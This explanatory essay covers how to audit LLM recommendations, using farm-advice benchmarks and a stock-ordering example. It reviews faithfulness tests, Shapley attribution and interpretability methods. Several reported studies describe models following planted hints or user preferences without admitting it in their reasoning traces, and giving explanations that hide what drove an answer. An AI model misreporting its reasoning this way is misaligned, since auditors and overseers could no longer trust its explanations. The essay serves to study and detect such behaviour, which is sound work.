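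It is also unclear how much the model contributed to the result. Researchers occasionally adjusted its recommendations when they had information it lacked or when conditions changed. If they corrected a serious mistake, the yield partly reflects their judgement. The disappointing profit is equally hard to attribute, because ChatGPT did not decide how to market the grain, and the university article cites simple marketing decisions as a limit on returns.

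The trial shows that a general-purpose chatbot can give timely advice that people can carry out through a growing season, and the crop did well. But it provides little evidence about how often such advice fails. By the time the university published its summary in April 2026, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with much stronger models. Because there is only one harvest a year, results from field trials of this kind will usually be for a model that growers no longer use.

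### How many cases it takes

Suppose one system gives acceptable recommendations 90 per cent of the time and another 95 per cent. The second makes half as many mistakes, which is a difference worth paying for. To detect it, the auditor fixes two error rates. A significance level of 5 per cent means that if the systems were equally good, the test would wrongly report a difference one time in twenty. A power of 80 per cent means that it would find the real difference four times in five. The standard formula for the number of cases per system is

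*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.90)² ≈ 430.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the systems, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. Detecting a large gap, such as 80 per cent against 95, takes only a little over 70 cases per system. The auditor needs fewer if both systems answer the same questions and tend to fail on the same ones.

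A farmer makes far fewer than 430 major decisions in a season. Suppose she follows 30 recommendations and none turns out badly. If the true failure rate were 10 per cent, this would happen about 4 per cent of the time (0.9³⁰). She can therefore rule out only failure rates of about 10 per cent or more, and she could still lose a crop if the rate were 5 per cent.

The planner has more data, but the orders are not all independent evidence. One product ordered weekly would take over eight years to supply 430 cases. A range of 100 products supplies that many within five weeks, but a cold spell or a late ship affects many products at once. If the results of any two products in the same week have a correlation of 0.1, statisticians divide the week's 100 cases by 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, which leaves the equivalent of about nine independent cases. The firm then needs around 47 weeks to reach the equivalent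 of 430. Replaying old decisions avoids the wait, but the archive still has to cover enough different weeks.

All this assumes that the auditor can tell whether each recommendation was acceptable. A stock-out alone doesn't show that a recommendation was unacceptable, because the base-stock rule is designed to allow some stock-outs.

### Scoring farm advice against experts' answers

Evidence from fields comes slowly, so researchers use benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with expert-approved answers. Early checks were informal. In *Can we trust AI to generate agricultural extension advisories?*, Koo, Devare and King describe a 2023 study in *Nature Food* that asked ChatGPT for advice for cassava farmers in Nigeria. They found the weed-control advice too generic or beyond the means of smallholders, though "not technically inaccurate". But according to the farm-software company Ambrook's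 account of the same study, ChatGPT got the timing of a herbicide wrong and would have caused significant crop damage. The study is now dated, but the two accounts show how much a verdict on farm advice can depend on who summarises it.

Later benchmarks are more systematic. *Towards Large Reasoning Models for Agriculture* (Zaremehrjerdi, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 open-ended questions that specify details such as the crop, the state and the conditions. The best of 13 models, a version of Gemini, passed 36 per cent of them.

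The 36 per cent is the share of answers that matched an expert-approved answer closely enough to pass, so some of the other 64 per cent may still have been good advice. Another LLM splits each answer into statements and compares them with the approved answer. Suppose the approved answer has 8 facts and the model makes 10 statements, 6 of which match. Its precision is 6/10 and its recall 6/8, which combine into an F1 score of 0.67. An answer passes if its F1 score exceeds a threshold that the researchers chose to agree with expert judgement. A sound suggestion lowers the score if the approved answer omits it. Experts produced the approved answers by refining the output of DeepSeek-R1, so a model that picks different but equally good measures is at a disadvantage. With 100 questions, the 36 per cent has a margin of error of about 9 points either way.

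Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues also asked ten advanced agronomy students to review 200 of DeepSeek-R1's answers, and the students marked 57 as incorrect. Their most common complaint was that the model gave advice on fertiliser or pesticide without a soil test. They also complained of advice that didn't suit the region, ignored cost or labour, or included outdated or banned chemicals. This list is more useful to a grower than the pass rate because she can use it to decide what to check.

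Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2026) reported much more favourable results in *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers*. They had agronomists in Kenya and India prepare 114 questions and answers and then rate the responses of several LLMs. The agronomists rated all the LLMs very highly, with no statistically significant differences between them. The team found it hard to write challenging questions with a single right answer, because the answer often depends on what grew in the plot before, how much fertiliser the farmer has already applied and which inputs she can afford. An expert may therefore rate a sensible general answer highly even though it is wrong for a particular field.

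More questions do not necessarily solve the problem. *AgriGPT* (2025) introduces a benchmark of 12,780 items built from 585 seed prompts, about 22 items per seed. A model that misunderstands one topic may fail many related items, so the benchmark provides less evidence than 12,780 independent items would. *AgroOmni* (2026) tests newer models on questions about agricultural images; GPT-5.2 answered 47 per cent correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 43 per cent. Those scores measure how well the models read images, so a grower can't infer from them how good the models' fertiliser advice is.

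The non-profit Digital Green checks advice one fact at a time. In *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) compare each answer with expert-verified facts and count the facts it leaves out, adds or contradicts. They report that a smaller model trained on such facts matches or beats frontier models on factual quality at a fraction of the cost. Digital Green built both the model and the test, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

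These tests leave out much of what determines whether advice helps. Kpodo, writing for the international agricultural research network CGIAR, argues that most benchmarking rewards technical accuracy and often ignores usability, language and trust. Kpodo proposes evaluating three levels: the model's answers, the whole service as farmers experience it, and the process around it, including governance and the role of human experts. Kpodo also asks for separate results for women and other groups, since a good average can hide poor results for some people. An accuracy score would also have missed a problem in one app, where farmers had trouble finding the controls for temperature, price and language because they tapped the text labels instead of the icons.

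A survey of more than 800 farmers who used the services that Collis and colleagues describe supports the objection. Satisfaction was high, but a third said the information was not easy to understand, even though the respondents had more education than smallholders usually have. Half of those who had not applied the advice said they couldn't get the inputs or couldn't afford to act on it.

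## Whether the model's stated reasons are its real reasons

The quickest way for the planner to find out why the model recommended 180 is to read the paragraph that came with the number. That paragraph is a self-explanation, a language model's stated reasons for its own answer. Suppose it attributes the larger order to the promotion. She would probably find this convincing, since promotions usually raise demand and 46 extra units is a sensible amount. But she could also test this by deleting the sales team's note from the prompt and asking again. If the model still recommended 180, the promotion can't have produced the number.

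An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it names the factors that actually determined the model's answer. Neither property makes the answer right. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that an explanation can be faithful to a bad decision. If the model had counted the promotion twice and its explanation included the double counting, the explanation would be faithful but the order would still be wrong. They add that plausibility depends on the reader. Technical vocabulary may convince a layperson even when a doctor would see that the explanation is flawed, and a new planner may accept an explanation about a promotion when a colleague who knows the product would not.

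Because the model's answers vary from run to run, the planner would have to run it perhaps a hundred times with the note and a hundred times without it. If 180 came up 52 times with the note and 49 times without it, the paragraph would be plausible but unfaithful. If 180 came up only 3 times without the note, the note mattered, although the paragraph might still omit something else that mattered.

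### Adding a fact to the prompt

Researchers often test a model's stated reasons by adding something to the prompt. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with a question about why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. A model answers "to be helpful" rather than "to take credit". The researchers then insert one word, so that Jordan *secretly* stayed late, and suppose that the model now answers "to take credit". Because the prompts differ only in that word, a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention it.

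For each insertion the tester records whether the answer changed (influence) and whether the explanation refers to the inserted fact (mention). After many insertions, the correlation between the two is the score. Suppose the firm inserts 200 facts into its old ordering prompts, such as a competitor's closure or a forecast of hot weather, with these results:

| | Explanation mentions the fact | Explanation omits the fact | Total |
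|---|---|---|---|
| Order changed | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Order did not change | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

For two yes-or-no quantities, the correlation is the difference between the products of the diagonals, divided by the square root of the product of the four totals:

(30 × 120 − 20 × 30) / √(50 × 150 × 60 × 140) = 3000/7937 ≈ 0.38.

A score of 1 would mean that the explanations mentioned every fact that changed the order and no others, while a score of 0 would mean that whether they mentioned a fact was unrelated to whether it changed the order. In this example the explanations mention 60 per cent of the facts that changed the order and 20 per cent of those that didn't, so they give the reader some information about which facts mattered. With only 200 cases, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.49.

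The correlation gives no credit for mentioning every inserted fact or for mentioning none. Simply counting how often influence and mention agree gives 150 cases out of 200, or 75 per cent, but a model that never mentioned any inserted fact would also score 75 per cent, because most of the facts made no difference. Some older tests count only the cases where the answer changed, and a model can get a perfect score on those by mentioning everything.

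The 20 cases where the order changed and the explanation omitted the reason are the most serious for an auditor. If she relied on the explanations, she would miss two in five of the facts that changed an order. She could not identify these cases by reading, because they look just like the 120 explanations that rightly omit a fact. About one in seven omissions leaves out a fact that changed the order. The mentions are also unreliable, since half of them name a fact that made no difference. An auditor who blamed a bad order on whatever the explanation mentioned would often correct the wrong thing.

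Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling a reasoning trace unfaithful because it omits a hint. Any short account of a model's computation has to leave things out, so an omission may show only that the account is incomplete. On questions that take several steps to answer, many of the traces flagged for omitting a hint counted as faithful by other measures, and for some models more than half did. In practice, asking for more detail may fill the gaps in an incomplete explanation, but it won't correct a false one.

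It is less help to someone auditing a single order. Suppose the model added extra units because the supplier's email warned of a late delivery, but its explanation mentions only the promotion. When the supplier phones to say the delivery will be on time after all, the planner will see no reason to change the order.

### Predicting the model's next answer

The planner has read that the promotion explains the 180, so she will expect the model to recommend about 134 when there is no promotion. If it does, she has learned something about the model from the explanation, but if it still recommends 180, she would have been better off without the explanation. Researchers use the term simulatability for how well an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to altered cases.

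*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps predict its answer to a similar case. The study covered 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. A second LLM, the predictor, was given the question, the answer and a slightly different case. It predicted the first model's answer to the new case, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then gave the first model the new case to check the predictions. They used 7,000 pairs of cases and averaged the results over five predictors.

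Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.50 per cent of the time without explanations and 82.05 per cent with them, so the explanations cut their errors by about 35 per cent. Across the 18 models, this reduction ranged from 11.0 per cent for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5 per cent for a small Gemma 3 model. Explanations from the weakest models tended to help least, but among the commercial models, those from larger models were not clearly better.

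Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even if it doesn't describe the model in question. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Among the leading models in each family, the predictor's gain fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent for GPT-5 and from 35.0 to 33.2 per cent for Gemma 3. Across all five families, the gain from the substitutes was 88 to 95 per cent of the original.

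The remaining advantage was small but appeared in every model family. It is evidence against Herrewijnen and colleagues' claim that models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs and so are unlikely to be introspecting. But most of the predictive value came from reasons that another capable model would also have given.

In one example of this advantage, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed her short time at the company, while Claude cited a combination of low salary, entry-level job, age and education. When the researchers changed her record to show more education and a longer tenure, the two models disagreed. All five predictors got the models' new answers right when they had each model's own explanation, and wrong when the explanations were swapped.

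Mayne and colleagues also counted explanations they call highly misleading, where all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. The rate was 15.1 per cent for the smallest Qwen 3 model and between about 6 and 9 per cent for the commercial models they list. In one example, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that with equal numbers it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. Both choices spare the women, but the explanation doesn't mention sex as a reason. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. These rates may somewhat overstate how often explanations mislead, because they include cases the predictors might have got wrong without any explanation.

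The gain also varied widely between tasks. It was 42.8 per cent for predicting diabetes but only 6.0 per cent for moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made the predictors worse (−30.4 per cent). A firm can't assume that a model that explains its medical predictions faithfully will explain its stock orders as faithfully.

### Whether the tests suit language models

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for self-explanations. They mean mainly tests that alter the input and compare the outputs, and they do not discuss simulatability. They give three reasons: a model can give different answers to the same prompt, trivial changes in wording can change its answer, and altered inputs can produce behaviour that reveals little about the original answer.

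Randomness is a serious problem for any test that runs each prompt once, but researchers can measure its effect. Mayne and colleagues had two models answer the altered cases many times, then calculated the score of a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B, this ceiling was 77.8 per cent on the normalised measure, and the model's explanations reached 35.6 per cent. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0 and 34.9 per cent. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of the first model's shortfall from a perfect score and a seventh of the second's. A fully faithful explanation would also indicate when the model was close to answering differently, but the researchers report never seeing one that did.

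The objection about wording is harder to dismiss. If removing a comma can change an answer, an inserted sentence about a promotion might change the order simply because the text is different. A tester can check for this by also inserting sentences that are irrelevant to the order. If the relevant facts changed 50 orders out of 200 and the irrelevant ones changed 40, few of the 50 changes could be attributed to the facts themselves. Herrewijnen and colleagues are right that existing tests rarely measure the effect of wording separately. Mayne and colleagues did try three versions of their instructions on one model and found no significant difference, but the versions differed only in the role they gave the model, such as physician or cardiologist.

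Herrewijnen and colleagues object to testing explanations with altered inputs, partly because an LLM may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. Models have continued to predict a text's sentiment after researchers removed every word that expressed it. But Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that this can be evidence that an explanation is unfaithful. If an explanation attributes the answer to certain words and the answer stays the same without them, the explanation was wrong.

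The other part of the objection, that many tests assume each piece of the input contributes independently, is strong. In the ordering example, the promotion alone could justify an order of 180 and a half-week delay alone could justify 186. Suppose the model uses whichever allowance is larger. Deleting either document would then hardly change the order, so a test that removed one at a time would wrongly indicate that neither mattered, and an explanation that truthfully named both would fail. Testers can avoid this by also deleting both together. The altered cases of Mayne and colleagues mostly allow for this, since they can differ in two features at once. They also come largely from real records, which reduces the risk that a model is reacting to unnatural text.

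The three objections are therefore reasons to use repeated runs, control insertions and combined changes, but they don't show that testing is impossible. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves encourage further tests and write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. They propose treating self-explanations as arguments for a person to evaluate rather than as reports of how the model reached its answer.

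There is stronger evidence that many current tests work badly. In *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) built tasks whose answers reveal which intermediate steps the model must have computed. They used these tasks to label 3,066 reasoning traces as faithful or unfaithful, then checked the tests against the labels. Most tests did little better than guessing. The best score for whole traces was an AUROC of 0.70, which means the test had a 70% chance of ranking a randomly chosen faithful trace above a randomly chosen unfaithful one; guessing would give 50%. Most other studies lack such labels. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) notes that existing measures are only proxies, and examines whether training a model to do better on one proxy improves its scores on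 the others. A good score on a single test is therefore not enough to certify a model's explanations.

### Training a model to disclose what influenced it

Cheah and colleagues turned the insertion test into a training method for two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They rewarded a model when its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed its answer or omitted one that hadn't. Some insertions were random words and others were nudges, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". Half of the insertions changed the answer, so unlike in the 200-case example, a model could not do well by never mentioning them.

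On random words, the correlation rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. On nudges, the reported scores are 0.664 and 0.607. The nudge scores need caution because the paper gives the same pair for another training method, which only trained the models to predict whether an insertion would change their answer. Identical results to three decimal places on both models are unlikely, so one pair may be a copying error. Models trained only to predict influence often left it out of their explanations and wrote that the inserted word hadn't affected the decision. Models therefore seem to need separate training to predict an influence and to disclose it.

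The training carried over fairly well to new sets of questions, with correlations of up to 0.691, but poorly to new kinds of insertion. Llama, trained on random words, reached 0.178 on nudges, but training on nudges did not help with random words. Qwen showed no carry-over between kinds of insertion. A firm that bought a model trained to disclose the influence of users' opinions would therefore have little reason to expect it to disclose the influence of a supplier's email.

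Cheah and colleagues measured success using records of which insertions changed the original model's answers, and they did not update these records as training altered the model. They acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from the model's decisions drifting towards the old records. The trained models' explanations also became shorter, which avoids false mentions but gives a human checker less context.

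### Reasoning traces

A model's computation need not follow the steps in its reasoning trace, even though the trace comes before the answer and so might seem better evidence than an explanation written afterwards. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) gives the example of a model asked whether the product of the two smallest primes exceeds their sum. The trace gives the product as 6 and the sum as 23, then concludes that 6 is greater than 5, so the answer is yes. The correct sum, 5, must have come from somewhere other than the step that supposedly calculated it.

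Several studies have found that a model's reasoning trace can omit influences on its answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that models followed biases planted in their prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert, without mentioning them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes both studies and repeats the hint test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 multiple-choice exam questions. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across the models.

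Young's range is wide partly because the models really do differ and partly because it is hard to decide what counts as acknowledgement. Three automatic methods, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave overall rates that differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points. A keyword search found acknowledgement in about 87.5 per cent of the traces but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, so a planner who sees only the final answer would miss most of it.

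Mayne and colleagues point out that such tests also become less useful as models improve, because they work only when the hint misleads the model. They quote Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no viable dedicated evaluations of reasoning faithfulness.

Newer tests more closely resemble how a business system receives information. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) studied 15 models with public weights, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. They asked the models questions of opinion and judgement, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, and included clues to the user's preferences. Each clue appeared either in the user's message or in a software tool's output. It was either a plain summary or a raw document,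 such as an email chain, from which the model had to infer the preference.

The researchers then counted how many traces recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, looking only at answers that followed it. This is a stricter standard than mentioning the clue, since a trace can refer to an email without recording that the email will decide the answer. All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when the clue came through a tool than when it came from the user, and less often for raw documents than for summaries. The gap between user and tool was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B.

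A related gap is the difference between clues in the user's message and clues from a tool in how often the models followed a preference without recording it. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap for seven models and widened it for four. For four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about clues in the user's message. Gema and colleagues also had another LLM look for answers tailored to a preference. Letting it see the trace as well slightly improved its detection when the clue was in the user's message, but made no detectable difference when the clue came from a tool.

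The ordering system probably resembles the least favourable condition, because software would usually fetch the sales note and the supplier's email from the firm's records and pass them to the model as raw text. The percentages may not carry over, since a supplier's delay is a fact rather than a preference. Even so, if a trace leaves out the email, the planner shouldn't assume that the email had no effect.

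Other studies of recent models found reasoning traces that don't support the answers they accompany. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined 697 traces from counting tasks that ended in a wrong answer. In 434 of them, the final number did not follow from the visible reasoning, and some traces only confirmed a number that had appeared before any counting began.

*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a statement followed from a set of facts and rules. On long problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly judged 91 statements to be unprovable, but only 11 per cent of its reasoning traces for those statements named the missing fact. It also wrongly rejected 97 of 100 provable statements, so many of its correct answers may have come from a habit of answering "not provable". The model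 would have scored well on an audit that checked only its answers if most of the statements were unprovable.

Traces can also be less informative than the shorter explanations that follow them. Mayne and colleagues compared the two for the Qwen 3 models and found that the explanations helped predictors more, although they averaged 135 words and the traces 722. This is compatible with Young's finding that traces mention hints more often, because a trace may list everything the model considered without making clear which items determined the answer.

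### Testing an ordering model

The tasks in these studies included exam questions, logic, counting, common-sense questions, moral dilemmas, matters of opinion, and yes-or-no predictions from medical, census and business records. None was an operational decision, though the closest were predicting whether an employee would leave and how a bank's marketing campaign would turn out. These predictions have only two possible answers, while a planner's order can be any of hundreds of quantities. Mayne and colleagues regard extending their measure beyond classification as an open problem.

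The firm would therefore have to run the insertion test on its own orders. It would need to decide how big a change counts, perhaps 10 units, and run each prompt several times. Testing 200 insertions with ten runs of each version would take 4,000 calls to the model, not counting control insertions. The result would cover only the kinds of fact that the firm inserted.

For a single order, the planner can ask the model what change would have led it to recommend 134, then make that change and see whether the recommendation becomes 134. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses this approach and counts an explanation as faithful if the suggested edit changes the model's answer. It also checks whether the edit is small and whether it involves evidence that people consider relevant. If the model replies that it would have recommended 134 without the promotion,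 the planner can test this by deleting the sales note and running the prompt a few times.

The planner can make some checks without running the model again. If the paragraph puts the promotion at 20 extra units and mentions no other adjustment, the order should be 154, so the stated reason can't account for 180. The planner can also look for evidence in the paragraph against the recommendation. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) found that when DeepSeek-R1 misclassified a text, its explanation cited more words that a simple statistical model associated with a different answer. Patil cautions that this is not a direct test of faithfulness. But if the paragraph recommends a larger order and also mentions that the last two promotions sold poorly, the planner has good reason to query it.

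## Tracing a recommendation to inputs and internal computations

The planner can also investigate the recommendation of 180 without asking the model for its reasons. In input attribution, she changes or removes parts of the prompt and divides the resulting change in the answer among those parts. She can do this with any model she can prompt. Mechanistic interpretability involves reading the numbers inside the model while it computes, which requires access to the model itself.

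### Dividing 46 units between two documents

Suppose the planner tries all four combinations of the sales team's note and the supplier's email, and suppose for now that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

| Documents in the prompt | Order |
|---|---|
| Neither | 134 |
| Promotion note only | 150 |
| Delay warning only | 144 |
| Both | 180 |

The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes each document from the full prompt in turn. Removing the promotion note lowers the order by 36 units, and removing the delay warning lowers it by 30. The credits add up to 66 units, though the difference is only 46, because the method counts the documents' joint effect twice.

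The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a payoff among players in a game, avoids the double counting. It adds the inputs one at a time in every possible sequence and averages what each one contributes. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, apply it to LLMs used for decision support. The share of input *i* is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)].

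Here *n* is the number of inputs, *S* is any set of inputs that leaves out *i*, |*S*| is the size of that set, and *v*(*S*) is the order the model gives when the prompt contains only *S*. With two inputs, *S* is either empty or contains the other document, and each case has a weight of 1/2. The promotion adds 150 − 134 = 16 units when it comes first and 180 − 144 = 36 when it comes second, so its share is (16 + 36)/2 = 26. The delay adds 10 or 30, so its share is 20. The two shares sum to 46, the difference between the order with both documents (180) and the order with neither (134).

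The shares always add up like this if the model's answers are stable. Two inputs with the same effect in every combination get equal shares, and an input that never changes the answer gets a share of zero.

But a share of the credit doesn't explain why the model recommended an order. A second model might order 160 with the promotion note alone, 154 with the delay warning alone and 180 with both, and its shares would also be 26 and 20. If the supplier withdrew the warning, the first model's order would drop to 150 and the second's to 160, so the planner can't use the delay's share of 20 to predict the change. She would do better to keep the table of four orders.

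The table also shows an interaction between the documents that the shares hide. Separately, the documents add 16 and 10 units, but together they add 46. Under the base-stock rule, allowances that small would barely affect each other, and the combined order would be about 160. The extra 20 units might be a sensible precaution against running out during a promotion, or the model might pad its orders whenever a prompt contains several pieces of unusual news. The Shapley value splits those 20 units equally between the documents and doesn't show which explanation is correct.

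### More inputs, more noise

Testing every combination of two documents takes four prompts, and each further input doubles the number. Ten inputs need 1,024 prompts and 20 need over a million. Naudot and colleagues describe a shortcut that tries combinations only within a small group of neighbouring inputs and leaves the rest of the prompt in place. With groups of three, ten inputs need at most 64 prompts. However, the shares may no longer add up to the total effect, and an input's position can affect its share. In one of their examples, two inputs with identical effects get shares of 1/2 and 1/4.

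Randomness in the model's answers causes a different problem. Suppose the software runs the prompt with both documents twice, once to calculate the promotion's share and once to calculate the delay's, and the model answers 180 and then 150. The shares are then 26 and 5, and their total of 31 matches neither answer. Naudot and colleagues avoid this by storing the first answer to each combination and reusing it, but they warn that this can make the model seem more consistent than it is.

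Storing answers makes the shares add up, but the shares can still be inaccurate. With the probabilities in the earlier example (180 half the time, otherwise 150 or 134), the order has a standard deviation of about 19 units. If all four prompts were that noisy and the planner ran each once, the promotion's share would also have a standard error of about 19 units, most of the 26 she is trying to measure. Running each prompt a hundred times would cut the error to about 2 units. That takes 400 calls, which is practical for one puzzling order but not for every product every week.

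Naudot and colleagues tested the shortcuts on GPT-4.1-mini, which had to name a likely disease from 4 to 10 symptoms. The version with stored answers agreed most consistently with the full calculation, leave-one-out's agreement fluctuated, and the small-group version fell in between. This was a small illustration with one model. It measured how well the shortcuts reproduce Shapley values, not whether those values help a person judge the advice.

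### What replaces the deleted text

Another popular method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), alters the input at random many times and fits a much simpler model to the original model's answers. The simpler model's weights serve as the explanation. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) warns that the random sampling can make the explanation change from one run to the next, or describe behaviour the original model doesn't have.

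Alterations to text usually delete words. An email that read "delivery will be a week late" might become "delivery be week", which no supplier would send. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that the model may refuse to answer such text. The planner then has no order to compare. *LIME-LLM* (2026) uses a second LLM to fill each gap with fluent wording, and reports more stable and plausible explanations than with random deletion or free rewriting.

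But fluent replacements also add information. If the second LLM turns the warning into "delivery is on schedule", the planner is comparing a delay with a reassurance, when she may have wanted to compare it with no delivery news at all. She has to choose the comparison herself. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) makes this choice explicit. It calculates Shapley values for the pieces of price information that an LLM receives before it answers a survey about inflation, switching each piece between the figure in the scenario and an average figure. Every prompt stays readable, and each Shapley value measures the effect of the scenario's figure compared with an average one. The planner could do the same by switching the delivery time between three weeks and four.

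The best attribution method varies from test to test. *Noiser* (2025) scored ten methods for faithfulness on six small open models. On one task, SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley approximations, averaged 1.95 and LIME 0.48, but on another both scored about 1.5. On the first task, removing one piece of the input at a time scored 3.01, and the paper's own method scored highest, at 5.07. These figures need some caution because eight of the ten methods have identical scores on that task for two different Gemma models, to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

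Even so, attribution can expose a fault that nobody would find by reading the model's paragraph. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) describes earlier work by Mohammadi, who used Shapley values on LLM decisions and found that seemingly uninformative parts of a prompt had a disproportionate influence. If 15 of the planner's 46 units depended on the email's polite closing line, that alone would give her reason to distrust the order. The closest example to business use comes from finance, where *Shapley in Context* (2026) applies the method to an LLM output that serves as a measure of risk and divides that risk among its sources in the text. It too names the amount of computation required as a limitation.

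### From neurons to features

Input attribution does not show what happens inside the model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study those internal computations, and their first difficulty is that the model's parts have no clear functions. A neuron in an LLM, one of the small units that pass numbers from layer to layer, typically responds to several unrelated things, so researchers usually cannot track a concept such as "late delivery" by monitoring a single neuron.

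Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a recognisable concept. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activity from a large dictionary of features while using only a few at a time. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that this restriction makes each feature more likely to represent one understandable concept.

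In a toy example with two neurons, the dictionary has three features: *promotion*, with activity (1, 0); *delay*, with (0, 1); and *shortage*, with (0.7, 0.7). Observed activity of (0.7, 0.7) could come from *shortage* alone or from a mixture of *promotion* and *delay*. The autoencoder chooses *shortage* because that uses one feature instead of two. This is usually a reasonable guess, but it would mislead an auditor if the model was actually combining the promotion with the delay.

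People or other LLMs also have to name the features by looking at text that activates them. These names can be wrong or too narrow, as the title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) suggests. According to the paper, limited resources, how the autoencoder is set up, and theoretical limits affect how complete the dictionary is.

### One answer traced through a model

Features become more useful when researchers can see how one leads to another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced these links in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to build a replacement model in which 30 million features stand in for the neurons. From it they drew attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the features behind one output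 and how each influences the next.

A language model completes the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised that answer, or it might have worked out the state first.

1. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.
2. The word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital city.
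3. These and the Texas features together activate features that favour saying "Austin". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin also contributes.
4. The researchers then went back to the original model and suppressed the Dallas features. The Texas features weakened, those for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model gave other state capitals.
5. Finally they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from the same question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento".

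The last two steps provide most of the evidence, because a graph describes the replacement model and is only a hypothesis about the real one. If the answer changes as predicted from the graph, the Texas step very probably helped produce the original answer.

A medical example is closer to operational advice. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a mild headache and high blood pressure, and asked for the one other symptom worth checking. The model suggested visual disturbances. According to the graph, the features that did most to activate those for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication the prompt never named, were for her pregnancy, followed by her blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits gallbladder problems, whose features were also active in the graph.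 The graph and the suppression test provide roughly what an auditor of the 180 would want, namely the intermediate judgement, the facts that led to it and evidence that it affected the answer. But in another medical case, Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from the graph whether the model was weighing up two heart conditions or had just suggested a common symptom.

### Words the model has not written

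Attribution graphs take a lot of work. A newer method, the Jacobian lens, reveals less but takes far less work. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, another Anthropic study of its own models. The lens translates the activity at a point inside the model into a ranked list of words that this activity tends to make the model say, now or later.

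To build the lens, they calculated how a tiny change in the activity *h* at one layer would change the activity at the last layer, *h*_final, from which the model chooses its words. They averaged this over many positions in a thousand prompts:

*J* = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*.

The averaging separates what a pattern generally makes the model likely to output from what the model happened to output once. A reading multiplies the current activity by *J* and converts the result into a score for every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary.

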